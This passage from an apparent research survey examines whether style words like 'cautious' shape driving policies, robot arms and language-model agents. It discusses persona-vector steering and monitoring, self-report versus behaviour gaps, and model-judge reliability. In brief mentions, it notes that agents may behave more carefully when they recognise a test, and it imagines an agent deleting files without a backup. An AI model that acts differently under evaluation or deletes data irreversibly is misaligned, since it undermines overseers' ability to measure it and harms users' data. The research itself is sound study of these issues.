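People drove 79% faster under the aggressive script than under the conservative one, while the *PersonaDrive* policy that learned from them drove 20% faster. This comparison is rough because the people and the models drove different routes. The policy was also trained on many recordings of a rule-based driver with no particular style, which may have made its three styles more alike. In *Drive My Way*, neutral driving is almost as slow as conservative driving, whereas people's neutral speed is roughly midway between their conservative and aggressive speeds.

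In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) relied on a language model's judgement for the meaning of their style words. In their system, one model writes a short instruction from a view of the road, such as to accelerate cautiously with a slight left adjustment, and a second model turns the instruction into movement. To create training data, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite an existing description of a manoeuvre and three seconds of the car's speed and heading. Gemini rewrote the description and added a driving style such as "cautiously", "normally" or "aggressively", using "normally" when the style was unclear.

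Speed and heading don't show why a driver stopped abruptly. The original description sometimes mentions other road users, which could help explain it, but the prompt tells the model to base the style on the car's motion. Most of the tests also used recordings of a single rule-based driving program, so "aggressively" can only refer to moments when that program moved more sharply than usual, not to the habits of an aggressive driver.

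The system drove well, scoring 88.81 with the original descriptions and 90.71 with the refined ones on a measure that combines progress with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. But Gao and colleagues also added written reasoning about the scene when they used the refined descriptions, which contained other details such as "smooth" and "wide". We therefore can't tell how much of the 1.9-point gain came from the style words. A more direct test would give the second model "accelerate cautiously" and "accelerate aggressively" in the same scene and compare the movements.

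### New scenes, verbs, words and bodies

Transfer to new scenes has the best support. None of the 220 test routes for *PersonaDrive* appeared in its style recordings, yet speed and acceleration still rose from conservative to neutral to aggressive. However, the researchers deliberately recorded the same types of situation that occur in the test, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer to new roads than to new types of situation. The robot arm's directional words also worked in simulation, although the training recordings came from a real arm.

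*Drive My Way* offers some evidence of transfer to new people. Its policy can also imitate a person's usual style based on a questionnaire about their background and driving habits. The researchers sorted drivers into groups by their past driving, then checked whether the policy's drives fell into the right group. They did on 11 of 12 routes for each of two drivers from the training data, and on 10 of 12 for each of two new drivers. This small drop is encouraging, but the questionnaire gives much more information than a single adjective.

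The clearest result on transfer to new verbs is gSCAN's 22.7%, from a small network in 2020. None of the robot and driving studies in this section trained a policy on an adverb with some actions and then tested that adverb with other actions. Researchers could test this in driving by using "aggressively" only for merging during training, then asking for aggressive overtaking. For a robot arm, they could train on "carry slowly" and "pour", then test "pour slowly".

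New style words are also largely untested. *PersonaDrive* would need new recordings to add a fourth style, and it states that whether the policy could use them "remains untested". Each indirect phrase in *Drive My Way* belongs to one of its three styles. A stronger test would use a word such as "timid" or "impatient" with no examples or numbers assigned to it, so that the policy had to rely on what its language model had learned about the word. LATTE, which did worse with unfamiliar words than with its training vocabulary, is only a partial precedent.

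No study in this section tested transfer to a new body. Park, Kim and colleagues used one type of arm, and the driving policies that received style instructions controlled simulated cars. A new body changes what counts as cautious or gentle, as well as the movements required. A cautious lorry driver leaves a longer gap than a cautious car driver, because a lorry takes longer to stop. A fair test would therefore compare each machine with its own usual behaviour. For example, researchers could train two different arms together, use "gently" only in the first arm's training instructions, and then check whether the second arm presses more lightly than usual when given the word.

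## Trait words and trait directions in language-model agents

The trajectory of a language-model agent that books travel or tidies a server consists of text: the user's messages, the agent's own messages and reasoning, its tool calls and the results they return. The agent has no grip force or following distance to measure. A tool call is a command to another program, for example to search the web, edit a file, place a bet or pay for a purchase. Some of these actions are harder to undo than others, which matters when judging whether an agent is "cautious" or "reckless".

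Researchers can use a record of an agent's actions to count its checks before irreversible steps and its questions to the user, and to measure the size of a stake. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) measures risk as the share of tool calls that run code or write files. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) uses a card game from psychology in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Each card brings a reward or a penalty, so turning over more cards is riskier.

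These measures can conflict, as they do for drivers. Suppose a user asks two agents to clear old files from a server. One asks four questions about folder names, then deletes everything without a backup. The other asks no questions, but makes a backup and checks that it opens before deleting the files. Which agent is more cautious depends on whether we count questions or checks. The comparison class matters too, since asking permission is ordinary care before deleting a customer database but timid before every web search.

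Unlike a recording of a drive, a transcript often includes the agent's stated reasons. These matter when judging whether the agent was "reckless", but they may not be its real reasons.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's activations that stands for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 in research with Anthropic, and *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) sets out its steps. Researchers write two system prompts, which are standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One induces the trait ("Respond like a strategic planner") and the other suppresses it ("Do not plan or outline"). The model then writes responses under each prompt, and the researchers subtract the average activations:

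v_l = mean a_l(Y⁺) − mean a_l(Y⁻)

Here a_l is the activation at layer l, Y⁺ is the set of responses with the trait, and Y⁻ is the set without it. The subtraction is the same kind used for opposed words in a text embedding, but the vectors come from the model acting out the trait rather than from the trait's name. The result can still include more than the trait. For example, if the model writes longer answers when told to be cautious, the vector may partly represent length.

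To steer the model, researchers add the vector at every step t of its response, with a strength α:

ã_l(t) = a_l(t) + α v_l

To monitor the model, researchers project its activations onto the trait vector without changing them. Suppose the projections average 6 for responses under a cautious prompt and 2 for responses under a reckless one. A response that scores 2.5 is then close to the reckless average, and a developer could have someone check it.

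Chen and colleagues also used projections to predict how fine-tuning would shift a model's traits, by comparing the example responses in the training data with the model's own responses to the same questions. If the examples have an average projection of 5 on a trait's vector and the model's own responses average 3, training on the examples will probably move the model towards the trait. Developers can make this prediction before training, but it is less reliable when the vector is only weakly linked to the behaviour they care about.

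The traits in this research include sycophancy, which is undue agreement with the user, and hallucination, which is making up facts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to models that have not yet learned to follow instructions. The model gets a description of a character, Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and writes what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet. Such tests measure only what a model writes in response to a question, so we can't assume that the same vector predicts what an agent would do with access to a bank account.

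*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers nine traits relevant to agents, including "resourceful", "autonomous" and "ethical". It found limited room to steer them, which its researchers had expected because developers already train models to have such qualities. A vector for "cautious" might likewise have little effect on a model that is already about as cautious as its training can make it, as with the robot arm and its "fast" neurons.

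### Steering a model's appetite for risk

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) compared a direction derived from words with directions fitted to a model's own choices. To get the word-based direction, they averaged the differences between Gemma 2's activations for about 20 words related to risk, such as "danger" and "daring", and about 20 related to safety, such as "caution" and "prudence".

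For the second, they gave the model 3,000 choices between two gambles. Each gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, with varying probabilities. The gamble the model chose stayed for the next round, and a new random gamble replaced the other. The researchers assumed that the model chooses a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

where π is how strongly the model prefers a gamble. A gamble with π = 2 would therefore beat one with π = 1 two times out of three. Over many rounds, the model ends up holding each gamble in proportion to its π, so the record of its choices reveals its preferences.

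The researchers then asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it, recorded its activations, and fitted a regression to predict π from them. They used the regression weights as the steering vector. They made a second vector in the same way, but with a regression that predicted the highest price the model would pay for each gamble instead of π.

One test of all three vectors used four choices, such as one between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Adding either fitted vector made the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The word vector had little effect. In another test, the model rated the risk of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam, from 1 to 7. The vector fitted to choices changed these ratings the most in both directions, but subtracting the word vector changed them more than subtracting the price-based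 vector did.

A model's behaviour was therefore a better source for a steering direction than words about risk. Erk and Apidianaki found that directions fitted only to ratings did worse than directions built from opposite words, but they had far less data than Zhu and colleagues, who used thousands of choices.

The fitted vectors may not represent boldness. They predict how attractive the model finds a gamble, and the most attractive gamble would presumably be a guaranteed $100, which involves no risk. A vector for attractiveness could increase risky choices just by making every gamble seem more appealing. Each test also involved only one answer, so the tests don't show whether a steered agent would take more risks over a long task.

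### Trait vectors over several steps

Yap steered an agent on tasks of up to five turns, in 50 scenarios that included coding and research. The agent, built on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. For each of five traits, Yap wrote prompts that called for a high or low level of the trait, fitted a probe to distinguish the two kinds, and turned the probe's weights into a steering vector.

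Without steering, the agent asked an average of 1.04 questions per scenario and made 0.30 other tool calls. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, it asked 0.12 questions and made 2.10 other calls. The share of its tool calls that ran code rose from 0% to 48%.

Steering with the risk-taking vector did not make the agent take risks, although the same direction could detect prompts that called for risk-taking. Its probe predicted the labels about as well as the probe for eagerness to use tools (R² of 0.795 and 0.792, where 1 is perfect). Both probes used the same layer, and their directions were almost at right angles. At its best strength, the tool-use vector raised the number of tool calls other than questions from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario. The risk vector reduced questions but didn't increase other actions. Even at its best setting, the agent made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, compared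 with 38% without steering.

Yap's measure of autonomy can give full marks to an agent that does nothing, just as a caution score can give full marks to a parked car. A run gets the full score if the agent never asks the user anything. At strength 5, the autonomy vector stopped the agent from making any tool calls, so every run counted as fully autonomous. Yap avoided mistaking this inactivity for autonomy by also counting other tool calls and the runs with no tool calls.

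All five vectors seemed to shift the agent mainly between acting independently and asking the user. Yap concludes that the model's behaviour has one dominant "agency axis", although the vectors point in very different directions. Some of the overlap comes from the measures, because the scores for autonomy and deference both depend on whether the agent asked a question. The results come from only one model, but they suggest checking whether a vector for "cautious" does anything that a vector for "deferential" does not.

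*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered models in strategic games using vectors for traits such as altruism and forgiveness. Adding a vector and subtracting it consistently had unequal effects, so altruism and its opposite may not lie on a single axis. Vectors for a model's own behaviour were also partly separate from vectors for what it expected of others. Caution could depend on both, since a player may hold back because it dislikes risk or because it expects betrayal.

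### Asking a model whether it is cautious

Asking a model to describe itself would take much less work than recording and labelling its behaviour. Han and colleagues tested whether such descriptions are accurate by giving 12 models personality questionnaires and five behavioural tasks, including the card game. Only about 24% of the links between a questionnaire score and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, about what we would expect by chance.

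When told to adopt a persona with strong self-control, the models described themselves as more self-controlled, but the number of cards a model turned over did not reliably indicate whether it had been given the persona. A prompt that makes an agent call itself "cautious" may therefore leave its willingness to take risks unchanged.

One objection is that general questionnaires predict specific actions poorly even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore compared general statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with specific ones, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in this game. They tested 11 models. In the same conversation as the task, the best general statements had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 with behaviour in the three tasks below. The specific statements did better:

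| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Giving way to the user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The drop in correlation for giving way to the user suggests the models had been following their own earlier answers, which were still in the conversation. A stated intention can work like an instruction, so it may affect behaviour without revealing a lasting trait. For the card game, the correlation was weak in both cases, and a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in behaviour. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the link with behaviour for any model that had lost it.

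In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in everyday tasks, such as limiting a child's tablet use. They defined 23 aspects of an agent's behaviour, including when it asks questions and whether it states its assumptions. For each aspect, they asked 14 models to choose the option that best described what they usually do. The models' answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random answers.

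### Stable habits and their names

Agents have stable habits, even if they describe them poorly. Song and colleagues built a profile of each of 18 models from half of the 86 tasks and compared it with profiles from the other half. The closest match came from the same model 89.9% of the time. It could therefore be meaningful to say that one agent is generally more cautious than another, if caution is among the habits that persist.

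Some habits of language-model agents are hard to change with instructions. When Gemma 4 31B was told to adopt its rarest behaviour on each of 23 aspects, the average frequency of those behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0%. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, but the requested way of handling missing information rose only from 1.6% to 11.6%, and in a smaller version of the model it didn't increase at all. How an agent handles missing information is more closely related to caution than its use of symbols is.

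*Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites research in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the assigned persona did. The persona effects that carried over between stories came from descriptions whose words correspond to actions. If this holds for agents generally, the instruction "check with me before you delete anything" should carry over better than "be cautious".

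In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found patterns in behaviour first and named them afterwards. They analysed 27,803 agent trajectories from 80 models and computed 318 features of the agents' actions and language. They kept the 79 features that were stable within tasks, consistent across tasks and different between models. They then reduced these to six traits using factor analysis, the method Osgood's group used on word ratings.

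"Deliberate" is the factor closest to caution, and it describes agents that analyse what they have just observed before they act. "Responsible" mostly reflects the use of words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", so an agent could delete a database without a backup and still score high if it wrote politely. The factor may be a real and stable pattern, but its name doesn't show that people would call these agents responsible. To test that, people would have to rate the trajectories without seeing the scores.

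The six traits also correlated only weakly with the models' self-descriptions on questionnaires. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Model judges

Researchers often have another language model score transcripts, because there can be hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to read. This judge receives a transcript and a rubric that defines the quality, the possible scores and what counts as evidence. A rubric for "reckless" might assign 0 if the agent checked that it had permission before every irreversible step, 1 if it skipped a check when little was at stake, and 2 if it detected signs of possible harm and continued.

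Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, has model judges score whole conversations. Its documentation lists dimensions such as "concerning", defined as concretely concerning or dangerous behaviour, and "disappointing", defined as disappointing or unwanted behaviour. Because these definitions partly repeat the word they define, the judge has to supply much of the standard. This is less of a problem when Petri is used to find transcripts that people should read, one of the uses Anthropic describes, than when it is used to measure how often an agent is reckless. Agents may also behave more carefully when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

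A high rate of agreement between model judges and people can be misleading when most responses get the same verdict. In *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from records of real agent use, a panel of model judges agreed with people on 81.0% of pass-or-fail decisions. But people passed only 16.7% of the responses, so a judge that marked every response as a fail would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 between the panel and people and 0.31 between the two human annotators. The panel agreed with people about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but the annotators didn't agree closely.

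Concrete rubrics seem to work better. Song and colleagues' judge matched the majority of three people on 83.5% of 364 labels. Their reported kappa of 0.83 implies chance agreement of only 4%, which seems too low for questions with about three options. If chance agreement were a third, kappa would be about 0.75, which is still good.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) uses a separate rubric for each task and reports 91.8% exact agreement between a model judge and people on 1,080 items. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave full marks where people gave half. A judge that did this when scoring an agent's safety checks would make careless agents look more careful. The human raters were told to use only observable behaviour and not to infer hidden intentions. This rule probably makes agreement easier, but a judgement of "reckless" made under it would leave out the agent's reasons.

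Agreement also varies greatly between trait words. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 300 samples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.51 for guardedness but only 0.16 for boldness and 0.12 for deference. All three words relate to caution, so a judge could appear reliable or unreliable depending on which word a study uses. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found the lowest agreement on questions of style, where people also disagreed with one another.

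Adding more model judges may not bring their verdicts closer to people's. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared 42 model judges with human raters on text in eight languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as the human raters did, but agreed with the human raters only 58% to 66% as much. Most of this gap closed on a rubric with a verifiable answer. A panel of model judges can therefore agree on what counts as "reckless" and still apply a different standard from people.

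Song and colleagues' results give some indication of how much a rubric's wording matters. Three model judges labelled the same 408 trajectories, once using the 23 specific behaviours and once using ten broad human values. On another measure that corrects for chance, agreement between judges was 0.72 for the behaviours and 0.38 for the values. The two tasks also used different formats, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. A more direct test would keep the transcripts, judge and scoring scale fixed and change only the word, for example from "reckless" to "careless" or "bold". If two agents swapped ranks when "reckless" was replaced with "careless", people would have to check whether the two words justify different rankings or whether the judge was reacting to the wording.
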